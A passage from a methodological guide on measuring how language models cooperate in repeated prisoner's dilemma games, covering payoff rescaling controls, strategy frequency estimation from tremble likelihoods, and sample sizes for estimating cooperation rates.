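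If the jump after defections had come between $b$ = 2 and $b$ = 3 instead, it would have suggested a weight between one third and one half on the opponent's points. If the rates after cooperation had followed the same curve as the rates after defection, there would have been no sign of a norm.

### How people respond to payoff changes

Psychologists and economists have varied the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma for decades. With the notation $T$, $R$, $P$ and $S$ from before, the best-known summary of a game's incentives is the K-index, which Anatol Rapoport proposed in 1967:

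$$K = \frac{R-P}{T-S}$$

The cooperation index is the gain from mutual cooperation divided by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, and it equals 0.5 in the game of giving. People generally cooperate more in games with a higher index, but the index cannot separate efficiency from private incentive. Raising $b$ from 3 to 4 increases the index to 0.6 by making cooperation more valuable to the other player, without changing what the cooperator gives up. Transferring a third of a point from the lone defector to the lone cooperator also increases it to 0.6, but does so by reducing what a player gives up by cooperating, and leaves the players' total payoff unchanged.

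Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, analysed 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants, using separate indices for two reasons to defect. Risk measures what a player loses by cooperating with a defector, and temptation measures what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. Risk best explained how cooperation varied between games that people played once, while temptation best explained it in games with a fixed number of rounds.

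*The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the 73 games in Mengel's data that people had played once or with changing partners. Only 36 were prisoner's dilemmas in which mutual cooperation produced the largest total payoff. In that small sample, neither risk nor temptation had a significant effect on cooperation.

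They then ran their own sweep with three indices:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{P-S}{P} \qquad \text{temptation} = \frac{T-R}{T} \qquad \text{efficiency} = \frac{R-P}{R}$$

The indices for efficiency, temptation and risk each had a low and a high value, which made eight games. In one experiment, students and online workers played all eight without learning the results between games. Raising efficiency from 0.2 to 0.6 increased cooperation by about 10 percentage points among the students and 6 among the workers. Raising temptation from 0.17 to 0.38 reduced cooperation by roughly 8 to 11 points. In a second experiment, 1,609 online workers played one game each. Higher efficiency still increased cooperation by about 7 points, but temptation no longer had a detectable effect. Risk had no significant effect in either experiment.

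Gächter and colleagues suggest that temptation mattered in the first experiment because people could compare the games, which drew attention to the changing reward for defecting. The same could happen to a language model that plays all the games in one conversation, so a tester should start each game in a fresh context.

People's beliefs about each other complicate these results. Higher efficiency also made participants expect more cooperation from the other player, and among the students this expectation accounted for 37% of efficiency's effect. A test of a model can avoid this problem by fixing the opponent's moves and telling the model how the opponent chooses them.

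Unlike the transfer sweep, the three indices also don't isolate the total. In one pair of games, Gächter and colleagues raised the lone defector's payoff from 600 to 800 and left the lone cooperator's at 20. This strengthened the temptation to defect, but it also reduced what cooperating with a cooperator added to the total, from 380 to 180, so a player who cared about both players' points would also have had less reason to cooperate. In the transfer sweep, the defector loses exactly what the cooperator gains, so the total doesn't change.

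People also do not always match a single row of the prediction table. Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), found that participants in simple games were more willing to give up money to raise everyone's payoffs, especially those of the worst off, than to reduce differences in payoffs. But they were less willing to make this sacrifice when others had been unwilling to, and they sometimes punished unfair behaviour. Models trained on human writing may have learned a similar mixture of motives, which would look utilitarian after cooperation and selfish or punitive after defection.

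### The same game in different units

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran the largest rescaling test so far. The prompt described a criminal interrogation in which the models had to keep their penalties as low as possible. If both players cooperated, each got a penalty of 2, and if both defected, each got 6. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10. They multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and changed nothing else in the prompt.

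Each of five models played ten-round games against a copy of itself, with the number of rounds announced. The prompts were in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic. Each player received one line that described it as cooperative or selfish, which gave four pairings. Ten repetitions of every combination produced 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. The table gives the cooperation rate at six of the ten scales.

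| Model | ×0.01 | ×0.25 | ×1 | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 | Highest minus lowest, all ten scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 37.1% | 45.2% | 43.5% | 40.7% | 40.1% | 8.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 64.4% | 57.6% | 63.3% | 66.3% | 65.3% | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 87.2% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 73.4% | 68.2% | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 47.6% | 45.5% | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.9% | 41.1% | 9.5 |
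| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 81.5% | 80.9% | 87.7% | 65.4% | 86.5% | 63.6 |
| Average of the five | 47.7% | 63.1% | 60.5% | 62.4% | 57.1% | 60.2% | 15.4 |

Grok's rate ranged from 27.4% at the smallest payoff scale to 91.0% at twice the original payoffs, while Claude's stayed between 37.1% and 45.2%. Chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of ten rates, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels between games 2,000 times to estimate how large that gap would be. For every model, the real gap was larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

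Averaging across the five models hid much of this variation. Cooperation varied by an average of 24.9 points within a model, but the five-model average varied by only 15.4. From the smallest scale to the largest, GPT's cooperation rose by more than 21 points while Gemini's fell by 11. When Han and colleagues removed Grok, the other four models no longer showed a significant shared effect of scale, although each model's cooperation still changed with scale.

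A small range within one model can also hide changes in opposite directions. From the smallest payoff scale to the original payoffs, Claude's cooperation fell from 65% to 37% in French, but rose from 53% to 69% in Chinese and from 35% to 51% in Arabic. Across languages and models, the range varied from 8 points for Qwen in French to 86 for Grok in English. These differences may not come from the languages themselves, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but asked the model to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues kept this inconsistency from an earlier set of prompts.

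Payoff scale also changed how the models responded to being described as cooperative or selfish. The next table shows the cooperation rate of players described as cooperative minus that of players described as selfish. At the two smallest scales, no payoff exceeds 1.

| Model | ×0.01 and ×0.1 | ×0.25 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 points | +21 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
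| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

At the smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. This effect reversed for Claude and Gemini at larger scales, but held for Qwen and Grok at every scale. Han and colleagues think the most likely reason is the story, since a cooperative suspect could be helping either a partner in crime or the interrogator. Qwen's overall cooperation rate of 43.5% is an average of 7% for the "cooperative" players and 80% for the "selfish" ones, so it is far from the rate of either group.

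Some of the changes with scale could be reasonable. Han and colleagues point out that the story and the description of the player stay the same while the payoffs grow, so they could matter more, as a fixed penalty would, when the payoffs are tiny. That would fit Qwen, whose response to the description was strongest at the two smallest scales. It does not explain why the effect reverses in Claude and Gemini, or why Grok's response was strongest at ×100.

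Noise that shrinks as the stakes grow also does not explain Grok's behaviour. Its cooperation rate in the opening round, when there is no history to react to, varied by 76 points across the payoff scales. A change that large must cross 50%, and reducing noise alone cannot move the rate from one side of 50% to the other. Because the effect appears in the opening round, it does not depend on two copies of the model amplifying each other's behaviour.

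The models may be reacting to the numbers as text. Grok's cooperation fell from 88% at ×10 to 65% at ×100 and returned to 87% at ×1,000, which would be a strange response to rising stakes. Most of the large changes occurred at or below the original scale, and the payoffs include fractions at three of the four scales below it. But the number of decimal places is probably not the cause. Writing the same payoffs with three decimals instead of two changed Gemini's cooperation by about 1 percentage point, whereas raising them from one tenth of their original size to full size changed it by nearly 10. Han and colleagues ran this check on only one model and don't claim to have found the mechanism.

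*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tells models how similar their co-player is to them and looks for the level of similarity at which they start to cooperate. Multiplying the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference to the results. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because no model's rate in the first study differed by more than 7 points between the original payoffs and ten times those payoffs. Most of the large changes in the first study came at smaller scales, which multipliers of 3 and 10 do not cover.

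The similarity study also varied efficiency. When cooperating brought the co-player more at the same cost, models started to cooperate at lower levels of similarity. A utilitarian reading is tempting, but a selfish player could do the same. If it believes that the co-player will make the same choice as itself with probability $p$, cooperating raises its expected payoff when

$$p > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{b}\right)$$

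This threshold falls from 67% at $b = 3$ to 62.5% at $b = 4$. An efficiency sweep separates the two objectives only if the model treats the opponent's choice as independent of its own.

### Rescaling as a control

Both of the other sweeps change the numbers in the prompt as well as the incentives. At $b$ = 0.5, the payoffs are 0.5, 1.5, 0 and 1, and half of the cells in a typical transfer sweep contain fractions. If a model cooperates less below $b$ = 1, it may be because cooperating wastes points or because the prompt now contains fractions.

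Suppose a model cooperates whenever the payoff for mutual cooperation is above 1. In the efficiency sweep that payoff is $b$, so the model defects below $b$ = 1 and cooperates above it, as a utilitarian would. If every payoff is multiplied by 4, then at $b$ = 0.5 mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each player 4. The model now cooperates, although a utilitarian would still defect.

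So a tester should run the whole sweep with the payoffs multiplied by several factors, such as 4, 20 and 100. These factors also keep the payoffs whole when $b$ and $t$ change in steps of a quarter. The tester should judge the model by where it switches. A utilitarian switches at $b$ = 1 and a selfish player at $t$ = 1, whichever factor is used. If the switch point changes with the factor, the model is responding to the size of the numbers and the sweep has not revealed its objective.

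When the units change, a model's general level of cooperation may rise or fall even if the model still switches at the same point. Comparing cells only within one set of units keeps this shift from being mixed with the effect of the incentives.

The size of the rescaling effect also gives a baseline for judging other shifts in cooperation. In Han and colleagues' French prompts, rescaling alone moved Claude's cooperation by 31 points, so a 25-point shift in an efficiency sweep with the same prompt, run in only one set of units, would be weak evidence of concern for the total. The baseline has to come from the same model and prompt, because both affected the size of the effect. The games should also be repeated, to separate the effect of the units from chance. When Han and colleagues repeated four of Gemini's scales, its cooperation rates differed from the first run by 0.2 to 3.8 points.

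The three sweeps cannot distinguish a norm-follower from a model that ignores the payoff table and cooperates out of habit, because both should cooperate at the same rate after the opponent's cooperation in all three. Gächter and colleagues made each participant answer eight questions about the payoffs before every game. A tester can put similar questions to a model in a separate conversation, so that answering them does not influence its play. If the model answers correctly and still cooperates at $b$ = 0.5, its cooperation is less likely to result from a failure to read the table.

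Experimenters need to shuffle the names of the actions in every set of units. Han and colleagues always called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B". *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), which reported an earlier rescaling test on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, did the same. If a model's preference for one letter grew when the numbers were harder to interpret, the resulting change in its choices would look like an effect of scale.

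The control is cheap. Han and colleagues spent less than $160 on their whole study, including pilot and failed runs. They also propose a version of the game that replaces the numbers with a ranking of the outcomes in words, from best to worst. This version could show whether numerical payoffs affect a model's cooperation at all, but it could not replace the efficiency sweep, because raising $b$ from 2 to 4 leaves the ranking of the four outcomes unchanged, so the description would be the same at both values.

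## Estimating which repeated-game strategies a model plays

Conditional cooperation rates describe a model's choices one round at a time, so they cannot identify strategies with a longer memory, such as Grim. Experimental economists have the same problem with people, because they can observe players' choices but not their strategies. They usually address it with strategy frequency estimation, which Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in a 2011 study of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The method estimates how often players use each strategy on a list of candidates.

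### Scoring one episode

For each episode and each strategy on the list, the analyst works out what the strategy would have done in every round, given the moves that both players had actually made by then. Let β be the probability that a player makes the move its strategy prescribes, so that a tremble has probability 1 − β. Every choice that agrees with the strategy contributes a factor of β, and every tremble contributes a factor of 1 − β. If strategy $s$ agrees with $a_{is}$ of the $n_i$ choices in episode $i$, the likelihood of those choices is

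$$L_{is} = \beta^{\,a_{is}}\,(1-\beta)^{\,n_i-a_{is}}$$

Suppose an opponent defects in rounds 2, 5 and 8 of a ten-round game, and the model defects once after each one. The table shows the moves that five strategies would have prescribed. Grim here means defecting if there was a defection in any earlier round.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Trembles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
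| Opponent's moves | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | |
| Model's moves | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | |
| Tit-for-Tat | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | 0 |
| Always Cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | 3 |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | C | C | D | D | C | D | D | C | D | D | 3 |
| Grim | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | 5 |
| Always Defect | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | 7 |

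With β = 0.95, the likelihood under Tit-for-Tat is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Under Always Cooperate, it is 0.95⁷ × 0.05³, or about 0.00009. The seven rounds in which both strategies prescribe cooperation contribute the same factor to each likelihood, so they cancel. Each of the other three rounds multiplies the odds in favour of Tit-for-Tat by 0.95/0.05 = 19.

| Opponent's defections, each followed by retaliation | Odds of Tit-for-Tat against Always Cooperate |
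|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 3 | 6,859 to 1 |

If the model had retaliated twice and forgiven once, the odds would be 19 to 1, because the forgiven defection cancels one retaliation. If the opponent never defects, the odds stay at 1 to 1, however many rounds the episode lasts.

The factor of 19 depends on the tremble rate. If β were 0.80, each round would multiply the odds by only 4, and three retaliations would give 64 to 1. The calculation also assumes that trembles are independent. A language model that misreads its record of play in one round may well misread it again in the next, so its departures from a strategy may occur in consecutive rounds. The true odds would then be less extreme than the calculated ones.

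### From episodes to shares

Let $\pi_s$ be the share of episodes in which players use strategy $s$. The probability of an episode is the average of its likelihoods, weighted by these shares. The method chooses the shares, and usually β as well, to make the whole set of episodes as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\pi,\,\beta}\; \sum_i \ln\Big(\sum_s \pi_s L_{is}\Big) \qquad \text{with } \pi_s \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_s \pi_s = 1$$

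Suppose Tit-for-Tat and Always Cooperate are the only candidates and the analyst has 100 episodes. In 60 of them, both players always cooperate. In the other 40, the opponent defects three times. The model retaliates every time in 30 of these episodes and never retaliates in the remaining ten. The estimated shares are 75% for Tit-for-Tat and 25% for Always Cooperate, which matches the split among the 40 episodes with defections. The other 60 episodes don't affect the estimate, so the shares describe all 100 only if the model would have responded to defections in the same way in those 60.

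In experiments with people, analysts normally assume that each person keeps to one strategy, so they treat all of a person's games as a single sequence. Bland's online chapter *Application: Strategy Frequency Estimation* does this with Dal Bó and Fréchette's data. The first participant made 25 choices, of which 21 agreed with Always Defect and 13 with Tit-for-Tat. With β = 0.95, this difference of eight choices would make the sequence 19⁸, or about 17 billion, times as likely under Always Defect as under Tit-for-Tat.

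Dal Bó and Fréchette varied the payoff for mutual cooperation and the chance of another round. According to Bland's chapter, Always Defect had an estimated share of 83% when both were at their lowest and 2% when both were at their highest. Tit-for-Tat's share rose from 9% to 46%.

### When every episode comes from the same model

In a study of people, a share of 40% for a strategy suggests that about 40% of them used it. Tests of a language model usually record many episodes from one player, so the same share means that the model played about 40% of its episodes as if it were following the strategy. Its play may vary because its output is sampled at random, or because the opponent, the action names or the wording changed. The shares therefore describe the model under the conditions tested, and a different mix of opponents could change them.

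The tester also has to score each episode separately. Scoring all of a model's episodes as one long sequence would assume that the model plays a single strategy throughout, and the candidate strategy that matches the model's moves most often would usually receive almost the entire share.

Variation within an episode is harder to interpret. Suppose one model tosses a coin before each episode to choose between Tit-for-Tat and Always Cooperate, and then keeps to its choice except for 5% trembles. A second model always cooperates after cooperation and tosses a new coin after every defection by its opponent. Both models retaliate after half of all defections. If each episode contains only one chance to retaliate, no number of episodes can show which kind of model produced those responses. With three chances per episode, the difference becomes visible:

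| Retaliations out of three | One strategy per episode | A new coin toss each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 7% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 7% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 43% | 12.5% |

Strategy frequency estimation will not reveal this difference if the list contains only deterministic strategies. Suppose the second model plays many ten-round episodes, each with three chances to retaliate. With the same two candidates, the method would estimate equal shares of Tit-for-Tat and Always Cooperate and a tremble rate of about 8%, which looks like an ordinary result. Adding the coin-tossing policy to the list would expose the mistake, because each additional episode would multiply that policy's likelihood relative to the estimated mixture by more than three, on average.

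The distinction matters for predicting behaviour. After retaliating once, the first model will almost certainly retaliate again in the same episode, while the second is as likely to forgive as to retaliate again.

### Choosing the candidates and the trembles

The estimated shares add up to 100% whether or not the list includes the strategy the model follows. Without Tit-for-Tat on the list, the method would assign the ten-round example above to Always Cooperate or Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, with three trembles. A high tremble rate may therefore mean that the list is missing a strategy.

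Including Random gives the analyst a baseline. Random produces any particular sequence of ten choices with probability 1/1,024, or about 0.001. With β = 0.95, the likelihood under a deterministic strategy is 0.0017 if the sequence departs from it twice (two trembles) and 0.00009 if it departs three times. So if a ten-round episode departs from every listed deterministic strategy at least three times, Random fits the episode better than any of them.

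Including more candidate strategies does not always improve the estimates, because many strategies prescribe the same moves in most of the histories that occur. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied people who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2 or each other. They estimated the shares of six strategies, although an earlier study of the same game had used 24, and warned that with such short games a large set could fit noise and leave the shares poorly determined. Some estimates were imprecise even with six. In one condition, a strategy that punishes each defection for two rounds had an estimated share of 21% among the human players, with a standard error of 16 points.

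They also tried lists that included Random and a version of Tit-for-Tat that opens with defection, and kept the list that did best on the Bayesian information criterion. This criterion rewards a high likelihood and penalises every additional parameter:

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of parameters the model estimates, $n$ is the number of observations and $L$ is the maximum likelihood. Lower values are better. Each added strategy brings one more share to estimate, so it is worth including only if it makes the data at least $\sqrt{n}$ times as likely, or ten times with 100 episodes as the observations. The criterion compares only the lists of strategies the analyst tries, so the best-scoring list may still be missing the right strategy.

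Analysts can now use existing software instead of writing their own estimation code. Anwar and Georgalos used stratEst, a package by Fabian Dvorak for the statistical language R. It represents a strategy as a set of internal states, with an action for each state and rules for moving between states. Grim, for example, has one state in which it cooperates and another in which it defects, and it never returns from the second to the first.

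The simplest version of the method gives every strategy the same tremble rate. *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method* (Bland, 2020) compared 60 versions and selected one with six strategies that lets the distribution of trembles differ between them. Trembles plausibly differ between strategies in language models too, since keeping track of an opponent's moves gives a model more opportunities for error than repeating one action.

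But if tremble rates differ between strategies, moves that two strategies both prescribe can still favour one of them. Suppose Always Cooperate has β = 0.95 and Tit-for-Tat has β = 0.80. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation then favour Always Cooperate by (0.95/0.80)¹⁰, or 5.6 to 1, solely because its users are assumed to follow it more reliably. An analyst should check whether the shares depend on these assumptions. They hardly did in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data. An analysis in Bland's chapter that let tremble rates vary from person to person changed no share by more than 4 percentage points.

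### Tests on players whose strategies are known

Before running real games with a model, a tester can check whether the method recovers the right shares by trying it on simulated players with known strategies, using the same opponents and number of rounds. Suppose half the simulated players use Grim and half use Always Cooperate, none of them trembles, and the opponents always cooperate. Both strategies then cooperate in every round, so the method cannot recover the shares, however much data the tester collects.

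Han and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift from simulated games against random opponents. It classified 98.5% of new sequences correctly when players made the wrong move by mistake in 5% of rounds or not at all. Accuracy fell to 93.6% when players made mistakes in 10% of rounds and to 81.1% at 20%. These results probably overstate how well the network would do on real games between cooperative models, because a random opponent defects often enough to expose the differences between the strategies. They also apply only to players that follow one of the four strategies.

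People can state their strategies directly, which allows a more demanding test. In *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023), 124 participants set the probability that they would cooperate in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. A computer then played these strategies for them in two sets of 20 games, and participants could revise them between sets. In the second set, 67% of participants had a strategy that sometimes randomised. Nearly all the others had specified Tit-for-Tat, Grim or Always Defect exactly.

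Romero and Rosokha then estimated strategies from the second set of games as if they knew only the moves. Using a list of 20 deterministic strategies, the method correctly identified Tit-for-Tat, Grim and Always Defect as the most common types. But it counted randomised versions of these strategies as the deterministic originals. This raised the estimated share of Tit-for-Tat the most, apparently because of a group of 21 people whose strategies resembled it only loosely. The most typical member of this group cooperated 95% of the time after CC, 25% after CD, 60% after DC and 10% after DD.

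When the list included randomising strategies, the estimates were wrong in a different way. They ranked Semi-Grim among the most popular strategies, although no participant had specified it. Semi-Grim cooperates after CC, defects after DD and cooperates with the same intermediate probability after CD and DC. Only ten participants specified a strategy close to it, even when Romero and Rosokha allowed deviations of 25 percentage points.

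The choice of which candidate strategies to list had already produced contradictory results elsewhere. Romero and Rosokha point out that two teams analysed the same part of Dal Bó and Fréchette's data. One estimated that 55% of people played Tit-for-Tat, and the other that 90% played a form of Semi-Grim.

These errors arose despite plentiful data. Each game in Romero and Rosokha's experiment had a 95% chance of continuing after each round, so 20 games would provide about 400 choices per person, compared with ten from a ten-round episode with a language model. If an analyst estimates that a model plays Tit-for-Tat in 60% of its episodes but hasn't also tested strategies that randomise, it is therefore safer to read "Tit-for-Tat" as "something like Tit-for-Tat".

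### Estimates for language models

*Nicer Than Humans* applied a version of the method to Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, which played 100-round games against opponents that cooperated with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 played like Grim against less cooperative opponents and like Always Cooperate against opponents that cooperated more than about 60% of the time. Llama 3 played like Grim throughout. The study scored each game separately and averaged the results. The scores measure how closely the play resembled each strategy and did not have to add up to 1, so they are not shares of episodes.

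Grim and Always Defect are also hard to tell apart against random opponents. If the opponent cooperates half the time, its first defection comes in round 2 on average. Grim defects in every round after that, so the two strategies differ in only about two of 100 rounds. *Nicer Than Humans* treats the resemblance to Grim as a sign that the models are more cooperative than people, who tend towards Always Defect in hostile conditions, but against such an opponent this comparison depends on the first few moves.

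Anwar and Georgalos had better opponents, since people react to what the model does. Their 234 participants played seven games each, with an 80% chance of another round after every round. Mutual cooperation gave each player 30 points and mutual defection 17, while a lone defector got 37 and a lone cooperator got nothing. GPT-5.2 had no memory of earlier games. The table shows its estimated strategy shares in the three conditions in which people played against it. Only rounds that come after a defection in the same game can separate the cooperative strategies on the list, and the last column gives the share of such rounds.

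| Condition | Tit-for-Tat | Grim | Always Cooperate | Other | Tremble rate | Rounds after a defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 90% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 3.0% | 46.5% |
| Chat before each game | 47% | 43% | 5% | 5% | 2.4% | 15.8% |
| Chat before every round | 64% | 0% | 23% | 12% | 3.4% | 16.1% |

The low tremble rates suggest that the list describes GPT-5.2's moves well. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the differences between conditions to the histories that GPT-5.2 encountered and advise against concluding that it changed its strategy. Their caution is reasonable because Tit-for-Tat and Grim prescribe different moves only if a person defects and then returns to cooperation before the game ends. Participants played about 30 rounds over the seven games, so a typical game lasted four or five rounds. With chat, fewer than one round in six came after any defection.

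But the conversations may also have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour, because they were part of its input. When people and GPT-5.2 could talk only before the game, about 10% of their combined statements described a rule like Grim, compared with about 1% when they could talk before every round. GPT-5.2 may have played more like Grim after announcing that it would. Testing this would require showing it the same moves after different conversations.

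The same shortage of defections affects the study's main finding about people. With chat before every round, Tit-for-Tat had an estimated share of 40% among people who played each other and 0% among those who played GPT-5.2. The estimated share of Always Cooperate was 15% in the first group and 40% in the second. Since GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, many of its partners had little opportunity to show whether they would retaliate.

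Han and colleagues' study of payoff scale shows how easily strategy labels can suggest more than the data support. The researchers compared each ten-round record with the four strategies their neural network had learned. If exactly one strategy matched every move, the record got that label. If several matched, the network assigned one of them. If none matched, the network assigned the closest one.

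Of the records labelled Tit-for-Tat, 94.6% matched none of the four strategies, as did 97.1% of those labelled Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. The labels for unconditional strategies were better supported, since 35.6% of the Always Defect labels and 23.6% of the Always Cooperate labels came from records that matched only the labelled strategy. Han and colleagues therefore describe the labels as resemblances and do not claim that the models follow the strategies.

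Some models did not match any of the four strategies very closely. GPT-5.4 Nano's play differed from the nearest strategy in an average of 2.0 out of ten rounds at the smallest payoff scale and 2.2 at the largest. Claude Haiku 4.5's play differed in 1.7 and 2.0 rounds. If both players chose every move by coin toss, each would differ from the nearest strategy in only about three rounds.

The list also left out Grim. Grim makes the same moves as Win-Stay-Lose-Shift if the opponent defects once and then always cooperates, and the same moves as Tit-for-Tat if the opponent keeps defecting. If the opponent mixes cooperation and defection after first defecting, Grim may match none of the four listed strategies, but the network must still assign one of their labels.

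### Own moves and the partner's moves

Han and colleagues also described the models' play without using strategy labels. They took the cooperation rates after the four outcomes and calculated three differences. With the model's own move written first, these are

$$\text{reciprocity} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{CC} + p_{DC} - p_{CD} - p_{DD})$$

$$\text{persistence} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{CC} + p_{CD} - p_{DC} - p_{DD})$$

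$$\text{matching} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{CC} + p_{DD} - p_{CD} - p_{DC})$$

Reciprocity measures how much more the model cooperates after its partner cooperates. Persistence measures how much more it cooperates after cooperating itself, and matching measures how much more it cooperates after both players made the same move. Tit-for-Tat scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on the others, while Win-Stay-Lose-Shift scores 1 on matching and 0 on the others. Always Cooperate and Always Defect score 0 on all three. The four-state version of Grim scores one half on all three.

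Persistence exceeded reciprocity in all five models, although only slightly in Claude. Reciprocity was positive in four models and negative in Qwen. Han and colleagues conclude that the models responded more strongly to their own earlier moves than to their partner's. Some studies use $p_{CD} - p_{DC}$ as a measure of reciprocity, and Han and colleagues warn against this. The difference equals persistence minus reciprocity, so a reciprocating model with strong persistence can appear to do the opposite of reciprocating.

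Persistence can also arise when an analysis combines players who behave differently. Han and colleagues grouped the records by model, payoff scale and language, so each group included both players that the prompt described as cooperative and players it described as selfish. Qwen's "cooperative" players cooperated 7% of the time and its "selfish" players 80%. Even if every player cooperated at its type's average rate and ignored the history, the combined data would show a cooperation rate of 74% after a player's own cooperation and 20% after its own defection, a persistence of 0.54.

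This is another mixture that looks like a single policy. Calculating the three differences separately for each description in the prompt would remove this source of persistence. A more direct test of whether the model responds to its own earlier moves would be to change one of them in an otherwise identical history.

### Several objectives for each strategy

Even a correct estimate of the strategy does not show which objective the model learned, as the following table for the game of giving illustrates. "Yes" means that following the strategy satisfies the objective. The other entries give an opponent or belief that would make the strategy a sensible choice.

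| Strategy | Norm-following | Utilitarian | Strategic | Myopic selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | Yes | Against Tit-for-Tat, among others | Against Tit-for-Tat, if γ is above ⅓ | No |
| Tit-for-Tat | Yes | If retaliation is likely to restore cooperation | If a defection suggests that cooperating will not pay | No |
| Grim | No | If only lasting punishment would deter defection | Against Grim, if γ is above ⅓ | No |
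| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | No | Against Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, with enough rounds left | Against Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, if γ is above ½ | No |
| Always Defect | No | No | Against an opponent that does not respond | Yes |

Each of the first three objectives is compatible with more than one strategy, and every strategy is compatible with at least two objectives. For example, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift suits both a utilitarian player and a patient strategic player if the opponent uses it too, because it quickly restores mutual cooperation after a mistake.

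GPT-5.2's estimated preference for Tit-for-Tat is similarly ambiguous. Tit-for-Tat follows the norm, but it can also benefit a strategic player, because people who expect retaliation have a reason to keep cooperating. In Anwar and Georgalos's game, retaliating against a person who defects again lowers the players' combined points from 37 to 34 in that round, but returning from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises them from 34 to 60. A utilitarian player would retaliate if it thought this was likely enough to restore cooperation. Of the four objectives, only the myopic selfish one is clearly incompatible with the estimate, because it would have led GPT-5.2 to defect from the first round.

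## How many episodes the estimates need

Conditional cooperation rates and strategy shares are both estimated from counts of choices, and the informative states often provide few choices to count. If a model cooperates in 18 of the 20 rounds that follow its opponent's cooperation, its observed rate is 90%. But a model with a true rate of 75% would cooperate in at least 18 of 20 such rounds about one time in eleven.

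### The uncertainty in one rate

The usual 95% interval for a rate $\hat p$ observed in $n$ choices is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. It relies on the central limit theorem, which makes averages of many observations roughly normal. For 18 out of 20 it runs from 77% to an impossible 103%, and for 20 out of 20 it has no width at all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates and found that even with 100 answers, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

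$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} \qquad \text{with } z = 1.96$$

| Cooperative choices | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% |

Testers who want at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate can use the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval, though it is usually wider than necessary. For 18 out of 20, it runs from 68% to 99%.

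A norm-following model may well show no violations. If its true violation rate is $v$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent choices is $(1-v)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $v$ is about $3/n$, so $3/n$ is an upper bound on the violation rate with 95% confidence. With no violations in 60 choices, the bound is 5%, and lowering it to 1% takes 300 choices. A model with a 1% violation rate would still violate the norm at least once in about 9% of ten-round episodes with a cooperative partner.

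### Telling two rates apart

Most of the tests in earlier sections compare two rates, such as cooperation after the opponent's cooperation and after its defection. The tester first chooses how often to accept a false alarm, conventionally 5% of the time when the rates are equal. The tester also chooses the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size and is conventionally 80%. For true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar p$, the number of independent choices needed in each state is

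$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The last column below assumes that the rarer state makes up 5% of rounds.

| True rates | Choices needed in each state | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 62 | 1,240 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 199 | 3,980 |

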